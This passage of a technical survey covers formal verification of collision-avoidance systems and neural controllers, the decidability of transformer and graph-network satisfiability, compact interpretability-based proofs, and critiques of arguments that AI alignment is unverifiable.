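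Jeannin and colleagues wrote L in two ways. The implicit version quantifies over all times and positions on the slowest path, which makes it easier to use in the safety proof. The explicit version is a list of cases without quantifiers, which a computer can evaluate quickly. Quantifier elimination could in theory turn the first into the second, but existing algorithms would take too long, so they constructed the explicit version by hand and proved the two equivalent. The main effort in the proofs was simplifying the arithmetic problems, some of which had 18 variables.

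*Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates the human work at hundreds of hours and presents a method for generating explicit regions automatically. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) revisits the same theorem and derives the safety of the explicit version from the proof for the implicit one.

### Comparing the proof with the table

The table stores scores for 648 billion combinations of positions, speeds and previous advisories. Jeannin and colleagues tested these combinations under 16 sets of assumptions about pilots' delays and accelerations, which took about eight days on a cluster of 480 processor cores. They counted a combination as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the proved condition but another advisory satisfied it.

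The first comparison produced billions of counterexamples, but many were harmless. ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later, whereas L requires each advisory to be safe even if the pilot follows it forever. After hearing from the system's engineers, the researchers proved a second theorem about "safeable" advisories, which a later advisory can still correct.

| Condition on the advisory | States tested | Counterexamples, depending on assumptions |
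|---|---|---|
| Safe if followed forever | 196 billion | 14.8 to 15.5 billion |
| Safe or still correctable | 648 billion | 32 to 899 million |

In one counterexample to the first condition, the pilot is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute and an intruder 600 feet higher is descending at 1,500. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and will close that distance in 20 seconds. Without advice, they would cross altitudes after about 10 seconds, while still 2,000 feet apart horizontally. The table advises the pilot not to climb. If the pilot levels off and receives no further advice, the intruder descends 500 feet in the 20 seconds and a near collision follows. The ACAS X team had independently found this behaviour in simulations and was correcting it.

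In the second kind of counterexample, no later advisory can restore safety. In one, both aircraft are descending, 300 feet apart vertically and 1,500 feet apart horizontally, and they approach each other at only 90 feet per second. The table advises the pilot to maintain a descent of 2,000 feet per minute. The strongest descent advisory available later is 2,500 feet per minute, which is not enough to escape, but an immediate instruction to climb would have worked.

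These counts do not measure how often ACAS X is dangerous. The proved conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary, so some counterexamples pose no threat, and the counts are not weighted by how often each state occurs in real traffic. The comparison is also a test of the table rather than a verification, because ACAS X interpolates between the stored states and nobody checked the interpolated values.

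### From an envelope to a neural network

Researchers have also trained neural networks to encode collision avoidance strategies compactly. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, show how to reuse a proved control envelope for such a network. Their method first translates the envelope into a formula that relates a controller's inputs to its permitted outputs. The specification for the network is then

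invariant → permitted output.

If a sound verifier shows that the network satisfies this for every input, the network can replace the envelope in the dL theorem and the theorem still holds. The verifier never needs to simulate motion, because the dL proof already covers it.

For the braking car, the specification covers all inputs with v² ≤ 2bd. At 20 m/s, the network must output full braking at distances from 40 to 54.35 metres, and beyond that it may output any acceleration between −b and A. Its output at 30 metres does not matter, because a car that starts within the invariant is never 30 metres away at 20 m/s.

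The specification contains products such as v², but most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues' algorithm, Mosaic, encloses each curve between straight segments and passes linear problems to the verifier nnenum. The enclosure can produce false counterexamples, but near any counterexample a ReLU network is a linear function of its inputs, so an exact solver can check that region using only the few input variables. This makes Mosaic complete as well as sound. Simple rewriting could produce up to 39 trillion problems for the aircraft networks, while Mosaic groups the cases efficiently and produced about 19,000.

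The aircraft networks have six hidden layers of 45 units, or 270 ReLUs in total, and choose among nine advisories. Teuber and colleagues checked them against Jeannin and colleagues' envelope for intruders in level flight, using a laptop processor. The results depend on the previous advisory:

| Previous advisory | Result | Total time (hours) | Unsafe regions | Time to first (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
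| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | none | – |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | none | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 | 0.04 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 | 0.08 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 | 0.97 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 | 0.36 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 | 1.39 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 | 0.53 |

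In one unsafe case, the network advises a climb and then reverses to a strong descent, which leads to a near collision six seconds later. The "do not climb" result needed the exact solver because linear approximation alone left false counterexamples. The two safe results are narrow. They exclude the advisory "clear of conflict", and a partial search with climbing or descending intruders found counterexamples for both.

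This specification covers the network's whole input range. The image classifiers in the verification competition are far larger, but their robustness properties cover only small regions around individual inputs. The guarantee also assumes exact arithmetic, so it does not account for floating-point rounding.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) extends the approach to a neural controller for a car. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (2025) extends it by generating envelopes for hybrid games, in which an opponent makes some of the choices. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer had already modelled aircraft encounters as such games in *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2022).

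### Enclosing the motion for a bounded time

Reachability analysis, the main semantics-based alternative, does not require anyone to find an invariant or write a proof. A tool starts with a set of initial states and computes an enclosure of every state the system can reach during the first short time interval, then during the next, and so on. At each control step, it also bounds the network's output.

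The result covers only the period the tool has computed. For one emergency stop from 20 m/s, four seconds is enough, because the car has stopped by then. A cruise control has no such end point, and its safety should not depend on the length of the trip. The excess in each enclosure also carries over to the next, so over a long period the enclosures may grow to include unsafe states that the system never reaches. Teuber and colleagues note that the time bounds are typically seconds rather than minutes or hours.

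*Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (Platzer, 2012) explains that even for very simple classes of hybrid systems, no algorithm can confirm every safe system as safe or every unsafe one as unsafe. A search of all states may therefore never finish, however long it runs, so tools have to approximate.

Calculations over a bounded time can still support a proof that covers unlimited time. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) uses reachability analysis to construct a robust control invariant, a set of states in which a controller can keep the system despite any permitted disturbance. Showing that the controller can do this for one control cycle is the induction step of the loop rule, which extends the result to all later cycles. The method represents the sets as zonotopes, a kind of symmetric polytope that is convenient to compute with, and produces a dL proof that the envelope is safe.

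### What the model leaves out

All these proofs are about a mathematical model. Jeannin and colleagues' comparison assumes that the positions and speeds of both aircraft are known exactly, while the real system works from sensor estimates. Their model also includes only one intruder, which keeps a constant vertical speed, and both aircraft fly straight when seen from above.

The model also includes the pilot, who responds immediately in the simplest version. A later version allows a delay, typically five seconds for a first advisory and three for a strengthened one, and assumes the worst permitted movement during that delay. No version covers a pilot who disregards the advisory. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting instructions.

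For the car, the critical assumption is the braking deceleration b. If a wet road reduces it from 5 to 3 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s needs about 67 metres to stop instead of 40, and the proof for b = 5 no longer applies.

ModelPlex, a method Platzer describes, checks such assumptions while the system runs. It derives a monitor from the dL proof and proves that the monitor is correct. The monitor overrides unsafe control decisions and, by comparing the measured motion with the model, can also report when the two no longer match. On a wet road, however, it would detect the weaker braking only after the car had begun to brake, when it might be too late to stop.

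## Transformers: what can be decided and what a proof costs

The collision avoidance networks take a few measurements as input, and an image classifier takes a fixed number of pixels. A transformer, the kind of network behind most large language models, takes a sequence of any length. Complete verifiers for ReLU networks split the problem into finitely many cases, but a transformer performs more calculations on longer inputs, and input length has no upper bound unless somebody sets one. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that researchers have addressed transformer verification only "sparingly so far".

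### Encoders and the inputs they accept

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied transformer encoders, which read a sequence of symbols and return one number. An encoder works in four steps:

1. An embedding turns each symbol and its position into a vector.
2. In each layer, attention heads gather information for every position. A head computes a score for each position in the sequence, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and forms a weighted sum of the vectors.
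3. A small feedforward network combines the result with the position's previous vector.
4. After the last layer, an output function turns the vector at the final position into a number. The encoder accepts the input if this number is 1.

Practical transformers compute attention weights with softmax, which makes each position's weight proportional to e raised to its score, so every position gets some weight. Theorists often use hardmax, which divides the weight equally among the positions with the highest score and gives the others zero weight.

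The satisfiability problem is to decide whether a given encoder accepts any input. This problem arises in verification. Suppose an encoder that screens messages must accept only those in which every key from a set K comes immediately before a value from a set V. A counterexample is an accepted message in which some key has no value immediately after it, and the verifier must decide whether one exists.

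Satisfiability is also a special case of this task. If every symbol is a key and none is a value, every message breaks the pattern, so the specification holds exactly when the encoder accepts nothing. Verifying key-value specifications is therefore at least as hard as deciding satisfiability.

### When satisfiability is decidable

The answer depends on the encoder's arithmetic and on whether the input length has a limit.

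| Encoders | Limit on input length | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| Hardmax, expressive position encodings, exact arithmetic | None | Undecidable |
| The same, with a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length | None | Undecidable |
| Any class that includes those in the first row | n, written in unary | NP-complete |
| Any class that includes those in the first row | n, written in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
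| Fixed-width arithmetic, periodic position encodings, softmax or hardmax | None | Decidable, in NEXPTIME |
| Fixed-width arithmetic, arbitrary position encodings | None | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |

A problem is in NEXPTIME if an algorithm that is allowed to guess can solve it in exponential time. The hardest problems in this class provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, and the same is true of EXPTIME-complete problems.

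The two rows with a limit n describe the same task and differ only in whether n is written in unary or binary. An algorithm can guess an input of up to n symbols and run the encoder on it in time polynomial in n. In unary, a limit of one million takes a million strokes to write, so this time is also polynomial in the length of the question. In binary, the same limit takes 20 digits, so the input can be exponentially longer than the question.

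Fixed-width arithmetic makes the problem decidable because an attention head with a fixed number of bits can make only a limited number of distinctions. A very long input must therefore contain a redundant stretch. If the length of that stretch is a multiple of the position encoding's period, removing it does not change the encoder's answer. An encoder that accepts at least one input therefore accepts one of at most exponential length, so a search can stop at that length.

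### From tilings to encoders

To prove undecidability, Sälzer and colleagues translate a tiling problem into encoders. A tiling system has a finite set of tiles, rules about which tiles may be neighbours within a row and between rows, and a prescribed first and last tile. The task is to fill a staircase with one tile in row 0, two in row 1 and so on, stopping at the end of any row. No algorithm can decide for every tiling system whether this is possible, because successive rows can represent successive configurations of a Turing machine.

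A staircase written out row by row is a sequence of symbols. For each tiling system, there is an encoder that accepts exactly the sequences that follow the system's rules. If positions, rows and columns are numbered from 0, row r starts at position 1 + 2 + … + r, so the position encoding includes these sums. The encoder's first two layers use them to find each tile's row and column. For example, row 2 starts at position 3, so the tile at position 4 is in row 2, column 1.

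The next tile in the same row is one position further on, and the neighbouring tile in the next row is r + 1 positions further on, at position 7 in the example. Hardmax lets a head select these positions, because its score can peak at any position that is a linear function of the current row and position. The third layer has heads that select the previous tile, the next tile and the neighbouring tile in the next row, and small ReLU networks check the rules. The fourth layer collects the results at the final position. All the numbers grow only polynomially with the input length, so logarithmic precision is enough.

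### Softmax encoders can multiply

This construction depends on hardmax, and the 2024 paper left the softmax case open. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) settled it by proving that satisfiability is undecidable for softmax encoders with just two layers, even without position encodings. Such an encoder can use only how often each symbol occurs, not the order of the symbols, but it can multiply these counts.

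An encoder can check whether its input represents a solution of x² = 2y² + 1, where x is the number of a's in the input and y the number of b's. The input aaabb and its end marker make six symbols. If all scores are equal, softmax weights every position equally, so a head can compute the share of a's, which is 3/6. A ReLU network keeps this value at positions that hold an a and replaces it with 0 elsewhere. The next head averages again and gets (3 × 3/6)/6 = 9/36, which is x²/36. The encoder obtains y²/36 = 4/36 in the same way, and 1/36 from the end marker. Since 9 − 2 × 4 − 1 = 0, the input represents a solution and the encoder accepts it.

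The method works for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, and no algorithm can decide which of these equations have solutions in the natural numbers. Two layers are enough because any such equation can be rewritten as a system of quadratic equations.

Tarski's decision method does not help here because it covers the real numbers, while an encoder with unlimited input length can calculate with natural numbers.

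Ordinary training can find such calculations, at least approximately. In the same paper, softmax encoders learned to recognise sequences in which the number of b's is at most the k-th power of the number of a's, for k from 1 to 5. They were about 99% accurate on sequences of up to 500 symbols and at least 94% accurate on sequences of 501 to 1,000.

### What the theorems leave possible

The undecidability results rule out any automatic method that always halts and is both sound and complete for the whole class of encoders. If an encoder accepts a forbidden input, a program that tries all inputs in order of length will eventually find one. But every sound proof system with checkable proofs leaves some safe encoder without a proof. Otherwise, a program could search for a proof and a counterexample in parallel and always halt, which would contradict the undecidability results.

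As with Rice's theorem, it is still possible to prove something about one particular model, or to build a sound verifier that sometimes returns no answer. Verifying a deployed model is decidable because the model has a maximum input length and fixed-width arithmetic, but the number of possible inputs is an obstacle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ inputs of 1,000 tokens.

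Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, show that an incomplete method can be useful on an undecidable problem. They verify programs in C-RASP, a small language designed to describe what transformers can compute, whose programs count symbols and compare the counts. To recognise balanced brackets, for example, a program checks that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the totals are equal at the end. They translate these programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control software, and run an existing model checker on them, which can test whether two programs accept the same inputs. Finding and verifying a program took at most 300 seconds per benchmark.

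These results concern the C-RASP program, not the weights of a trained transformer. C-RASP also allows only linear comparisons of counts, so it cannot describe the encoders that learned to compare one count with the square of another.

Translating the transformer itself takes more computation. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) presents a reduction for decoder-only transformers, which generate text token by token. The reduction requires matrices whose size grows as the vocabulary size to the power 2θ, where θ limits the length of the strings considered. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and θ = 5, that is about 10⁴⁷. Nobody has yet tried the method on a real language model.

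### Masked transformers and graph networks

Fixed-width arithmetic does not always keep satisfiability within NEXPTIME. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) examines encoders with masking, which lets each position attend only to positions before or after it. Each head selects one position, the leftmost or rightmost of those with the highest score. Satisfiability for these encoders is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. This holds even when each value has a fixed number of bits, provided the order of operations is also fixed, because that order affects floating-point sums.

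The difficulty comes from how much a small encoder of this type can describe. An encoder of size polynomial in N can implement a counter that runs up to 2 to the power 2ᴺ, so its shortest accepted input can be at least that long. For N = 10, that is a number with 309 digits. Bergsträßer and colleagues also show how to translate any such encoder into the temporal logic LTL, but the formula may be exponentially larger. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) studies state space models, an alternative to transformers, and reaches results similar to those of Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange.

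The same question arises for graph neural networks, because a graph can have any number of nodes. In each layer, every node adds up the vectors of its neighbours and combines the sum with its own vector. Some networks also add up the vectors of all nodes in the graph, an operation called global readout. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that labels power plants as essential. A specification might require this label for every plant that serves more than a thousand users.

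*Degree-bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation is NEXPTIME-hard* (Sälzer, 2026) collects the known results in the following table and adds the last one. Truncated ReLU is ReLU with its output capped at 1.

| Sums over | Arithmetic and inputs | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours and all nodes, in the same layer | Exact, truncated ReLU, finitely many node labels | Undecidable |
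| Neighbours only | Exact, ordinary ReLU, finitely many node labels | Undecidable |
| Neighbours only | Exact, truncated ReLU, finitely many node labels | PSPACE-complete |
| Neighbours only | Fixed-width | PSPACE-complete |
| Neighbours and all nodes | Fixed-width | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Neighbours only, at most three per node | Exact, truncated ReLU, any fractions as labels | NEXPTIME-complete |

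Capping each unit's output thus makes an undecidable problem decidable. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2025) proves the fixed-width result without global readout, and Chernobrovkin and colleagues prove the corresponding result with global readout. They also show that the problem becomes NP-complete if the search is restricted to counterexamples with a limited number of nodes.

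OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proposed the proof idea for the newest result. A single fraction can store the whole tape of a Turing machine in its digits, so a node's label can hold the first and last configurations of a stretch of computation. The node's two children do the same for the two halves of the stretch, and their children for the quarters. Since p halvings divide a computation of 2ᵖ steps into single steps, the network can check the whole computation in about p rounds of messages.

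### Shorter proofs from understanding the weights

A proof about one transformer can exploit facts that hold for its particular weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested how much this helps. They trained 151 transformers, from different random starting points, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head and no feedforward network. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of all inputs. The goal was to prove a lower bound on this accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs.

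Each proof has two parts: a theorem that a certain program returns a valid lower bound for every model of this architecture, and a record of running that program on one model's weights. The record makes up almost all of the proof, so Gross and colleagues measure proof length by the number of arithmetic operations in the record.

The longest proof runs the model on every input. It gives the exact accuracy, but its length grows exponentially with the length of the input sequence. To find shorter proofs, the researchers used mechanistic interpretability, the practice of working out which algorithm a network's weights implement. They found that the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, and that increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. The head then copies what it attends to, so the largest number dominates the output. The order of the numbers has almost no effect.

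A shorter proof, called the cubic proof, uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average. If the model is correct on every input with at most three different numbers, it is also correct on the more varied inputs built from them. The program therefore checks combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other, and the count of these combinations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. Sub-cubic proofs reduce the work further. Since attention depends mostly on a number's size, the program can group all sufficiently small numbers and allow for the worst case among them.

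| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2 |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention scores | 2²² | 67.5 |
| Sub-cubic, without correction for shared variables | 2²¹ | 34.9 |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than the exhaustive one, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The next step shortens the proof only 16-fold and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points. Simplifying the attention scores saved no computation at this size, partly because the researchers found no efficient way to bound the copying step, which still required multiplying full matrices.

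The correction in the last row addresses a problem that interval bounds also had. Suppose a program bounds the sum of y and −y, where y lies between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but minimising each term separately gives a lower bound of 0 + (−10) = −10. Gross and colleagues first move the predictable part of one term into the other, which in this example gives a bound of exactly 0. They tried 102 proof strategies, most of which combined techniques like this one.

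The bounds also depend on how well the explanation fits the model. Some proofs treat attention scores as if they depended only on the size of the number attended to. Among proofs of the same type and length, those for models that fit this description better tend to certify higher accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of a network, because a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound and a simpler one gives a shorter proof.

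Whatever the explanation leaves out appears in the proof as noise. The attention scores come from a product of several matrices, each of which is a simple pattern plus a small remainder. In the trained models these remainders mostly don't reinforce each other, but nobody has a short argument for why, so the program must allow for the worst combination. For example, a thousand errors of 0.01 each typically add up to about 0.3 if their signs are random, but to 10 in the worst case. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the certified accuracy became trivial.

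They suspect that in many networks no short explanation of the cancellation exists. If so, the problem will be worse in deeper models, because errors can compound from layer to layer. As an alternative, they suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates of typical behaviour, which would no longer be proofs in the usual sense. Their experiments do not show how well the method would work on models with feedforward networks or on tasks more complex than finding a maximum.

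### Certificates for larger models

Andric (2025) applies *BlockCert* to real language models: GPT-2 small, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B (about three billion). BlockCert copies each block, or layer, of a model and issues a certificate that records how closely the copy's outputs match the original's. An independent program can recompute these figures, but they cover only the prompts that Andric ran. The larger of the two prompt sets for TinyLlama contained ten prompts with 251 tokens in total. The copies use the original weights, so the recorded errors reflect numerical differences between two implementations, not the accuracy of a simplified explanation.

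BlockCert includes a theorem, proved in Lean, that extends error bounds for single blocks to the whole model. Suppose the copy of block i differs from the original by at most εᵢ on every input, and block j magnifies differences by a factor of at most Lⱼ. Then the outputs of the two models differ by at most

Σᵢ εᵢ · Lᵢ₊₁ · Lᵢ₊₂ · … · Lₙ,

where n is the last block. The theorem is sound, but the measurements do not satisfy its first condition, because Andric knows εᵢ only for the sampled prompts.

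Even if the condition held, the resulting bound would be too loose to be useful, which is the noise problem on a larger scale. For five of TinyLlama's 22 blocks, Andric reports upper bounds on L between about 160,000 and 600,000. An error of 0.002 in the first block, magnified by the other four alone, could reach 6 × 10¹⁸. The largest difference Andric observed anywhere in the model was about 2.

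Other recent work covers more inputs by proving narrower claims or using smaller models. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) proves that a model's output after a certain fixed string is the same for every continuation up to a given length. Its algorithm does not list the continuations, and its running time grows only polynomially with their length. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the attention weights for all inputs near a given one, which can show that the same positions stay the most important. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) extracts a small circuit from a transformer and uses a solver to check whether it makes the same decisions as a short program.

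| Work | What it certifies | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | A lower bound on accuracy | All inputs of the task |
| Stambler and colleagues | The output ignores the continuation | All continuations of one string, up to a set length |
| *Towards Verifiable Transformers* | A circuit agrees with a short program | A domain declared in advance |
| Zhang and colleagues | Properties of attention weights | A small region around one input |
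| Andric, block errors | A copied block matches the original | Sampled prompts only |

The size of the largest transformer covered by such proofs depends on what counts as a property of the transformer, because some properties, such as softmax weights adding up to 1, hold trivially at any size. Among these works, TinyLlama is the largest model with a less trivial result that covers more than sampled inputs. Using an established bounding tool, Andric certified upper bounds on how much the feedforward parts of five blocks can magnify small changes, for all internal vectors within a ball of radius 1. The bounds range from about 1,100 to 1,900. They limit the sensitivity of some components but imply nothing useful about the text the model produces.

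Guarantees about a complete transformer's answers exist only for much smaller models. Gross and colleagues worked with one-layer transformers, and Stambler and colleagues tested their algorithm on a one-layer model. The vision transformers in the verification competition are also small, and the robustness properties checked for them are local.

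## Claims that no verifier can certify every AI system

The undecidability results for transformers concern particular classes of encoders, but several recent papers make broader claims about what verifiers cannot do for advanced AI, based on theorems about all programs. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) uses such theorems to argue that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment, meaning that AI systems act in accordance with human values. One of the theorems it uses is Agarwal's 2026 result that no algorithm can decide, for every Turing-complete system (one that can carry out any computation), whether the system has a given alignment property on all inputs. The theorems are correct, but some of the conclusions do not follow from them.

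### Rice, Trakhtenbrot and Chaitin

Henry Gordon Rice proved in a 1951 dissertation that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. The proof relies on Turing's result that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts. If such an algorithm existed, a program could run it on the program's own text and then do the opposite of the result.

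Suppose an algorithm V decides some property P of the function that a program computes. Assume that a program that never returns anything lacks P (if it has P, use "not P" instead), and let q be a program that has P. For any program a and input i, write a new program t with two steps:

1. Run a on i and ignore the result.
2. Run q on the input given to t, and return the result.

If a halts on i, then t computes the same function as q, so t has P. If a does not halt on i, t never returns anything, so it lacks P. V's answer for t therefore reveals whether a halts on i. No algorithm can determine this for every a and i, so V cannot exist.

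The same construction works for actions if step 2 opens a safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so anyone who certifies the program has proved the conjecture. Testing does not help, because there is no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸.

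Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can determine, for every first-order sentence, whether it has a finite model. Considering only finite models, on the grounds that real computers are finite, therefore does not avoid undecidability. For each Turing machine M, there is a sentence φ whose finite models describe runs of M from the start until it halts, so φ has a finite model exactly if M halts.

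A program can list the sentences that have finite models by trying all models in order of size. It cannot list the sentences that are true in all finite models, because "not φ" is one of them exactly if M never halts. This reverses the situation for models of any size, where the completeness theorem lets a program list the valid sentences. *The umbilical cord of finite model theory* (2023) points out that there is no reasonable deductive system for truth in all finite models. *Trakhtenbrot's Theorem in Coq* (Kirst and Larchey-Wendling, 2021) verifies the result with a proof assistant and shows that a single symbol for a relation between two objects is enough to make the problem undecidable. The problem is decidable if every symbol applies to one object at a time.

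The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x. Most long strings have a complexity close to their length, because there are too few short programs to print them all. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a sound theory whose theorems a program can list cannot prove "K(x) > n" for any string x once n exceeds a limit that depends on the theory. If it could, a program could search the theory's proofs for such a statement and print the x it mentions. The program needs only a description of the theory and the number n, which takes about log n digits. For large n the program is shorter than n, so K(x) is less than n and the theory has proved something false.

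### From three theorems to a trilemma

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, combines the theorems of Rice, Gödel and Trakhtenbrot. In this argument an AGI is a system that is Turing-complete and can modify itself without restriction. The part about fixed systems has four steps:

1. When inputs are unlimited, Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that decides whether any given program is safe.
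2. A formal system that can reason about an AGI contains Peano arithmetic, so by Gödel's theorem it leaves some true safety claims unproved.
3. On one finite machine, exhaustive search can decide safety, but the problem is PSPACE-hard and takes too long in the worst case.
4. Across all finite hardware configurations, Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out an algorithm again.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable, where "tractable" means that it runs in polynomial time. This is true of a verifier that must handle every program and every specification, and Rice's theorem is almost enough to prove it. It is also consistent with the neural network verifiers discussed earlier, which verify many networks even though each verifier is either incomplete or sometimes slow.

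Gumbau Mezquita also makes the stronger claim that no algorithm can certify the safety of any system expressive enough to be an AGI. This does not follow, because undecidability is a property of an infinite set of questions. For one program and one specification, the answer is either "yes" or "no", and a trivial program prints the right one. The difficulty is knowing which answer is right, and a proof can establish that.

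A Turing-complete system can have an easy safety proof. For example, an interpreter that controls a robot arm might run any program it receives, including programs that rewrite themselves, but skip every command to open the arm's guard. It can still compute every computable function, and a short induction on its main loop shows that it never opens the guard.

The second step misdescribes first-order logic. According to the paper, first-order logic is too weak and "does not contain PA", so designers must choose between its complete proof system and the greater expressiveness of second-order logic. But Peano arithmetic and ZFC are both first-order theories, so designers can reason about arithmetic and still have a complete proof system. They cannot have a first-order theory whose only model is the natural numbers. The mistake seems to come from the paper's definition of Peano arithmetic as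 the structure of the natural numbers with addition and multiplication, rather than as a theory. Gödel's theorem does apply to both theories, so each leaves some true safety claims unproved, but this does not show that the claim about any particular AI system is among them.

In the third step, Gumbau Mezquita states that some specifications have no sub-exponential verification procedure if P ≠ PSPACE. That assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures, and ruling out all sub-exponential ones requires a stronger assumption. For example, an algorithm that takes n^(log₂ n) steps is slower than any polynomial-time algorithm but still sub-exponential. For n = 1,000, it takes about 10³⁰ steps, compared with 10³⁰¹ for an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps.

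PSPACE-hardness also describes how difficulty grows across a family of problems, so it implies nothing about a single machine with a single specification. The paper's example is chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions on the standard board. The paper calls chess on an N × N board PSPACE-complete, which is true only if the number of moves is bounded by a polynomial in N. Without such a bound, it is EXPTIME-complete. Perfect play may well be infeasible, but proving that a chess program makes only legal moves does not require solving the game.

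The fourth step sets a stronger requirement than a guarantee needs. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out an algorithm that decides, for every sentence, whether it is true in all finite models. A designer needs to show only that one sentence is true, either in one machine or, as in the proof for the robot arm, in all machines that satisfy certain axioms. Gumbau Mezquita replies that an AGI may turn itself into any finite configuration, so its guarantee has to hold for all of them. Even if a system can modify itself, the guarantee has to cover only the configurations it can produce, and a designer can restrict those.

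### Complex inputs and simple policies

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, uses Chaitin's argument to find a limit on verifying individual decisions. Hasan encodes each decision as a string x containing the system's input, its output and a policy, such as a minimum stopping distance. P(x) means that the output satisfies the policy for that input.

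The paper assumes that compliant decisions are common, meaning that there is a constant d such that, for infinitely many lengths m, at least 2^(m−d) of the strings of length m satisfy P. Fewer than 2^(m−d) strings have complexity below m − d, so at least one compliant string of each such length has complexity m − d or more.

The main theorem concerns any sound theory T whose proofs a program can list and which can express the statements involved. For all sufficiently large n, T proves no statement of the form

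P(x) and K(x) > n.

The theorem is correct and does not depend on P. A theory that proves both halves of the statement also proves K(x) > n, which Chaitin's theorem already rules out.

Hasan then infers that T cannot certify all compliant decisions whose complexity exceeds a fixed bound. The policy P(x), meaning "the first bit of x is 0", is a counterexample. Half of all strings of any length comply, so the assumption holds with d = 1. Yet any theory that can describe strings proves P(x) for every compliant x, however complex, because the proof depends only on the first bit. The theory cannot prove that x is complex, but certifying compliance does not require that.

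The same is true of realistic policies whenever a program can check a single decision. Suppose the braking car must always be able to stop in time, which requires v² ≤ 2bd. At a speed v of 20 m/s, with a deceleration b of 5 m/s² and an obstacle at a distance d of 50 metres, the check is 400 ≤ 500. If x also contains a camera image of random noise, the complexity of x may be enormous, but the calculation stays the same. The calculation, written out step by step, is a proof, so a theory with basic arithmetic can certify every compliant decision.

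Hasan recommends that systems attach a proof to each decision so that a checker can confirm it. This is a sensible design, but if the inference held, some compliant decisions would have no proof in the checker's theory, and systems would have nothing to attach to them.

No finite calculation can settle, in general, whether a program satisfies a policy about everything it will ever do. The limits found by Rice and Gödel apply to such policies, but not because programs are complex. A program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and stops when it finds one is only a few lines long, yet no one knows whether it will ever stop.

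### Safe, trusted and general

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, consider AI systems that may answer a question or abstain. They use these definitions:

- A system is safe if it never gives a false answer.
- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

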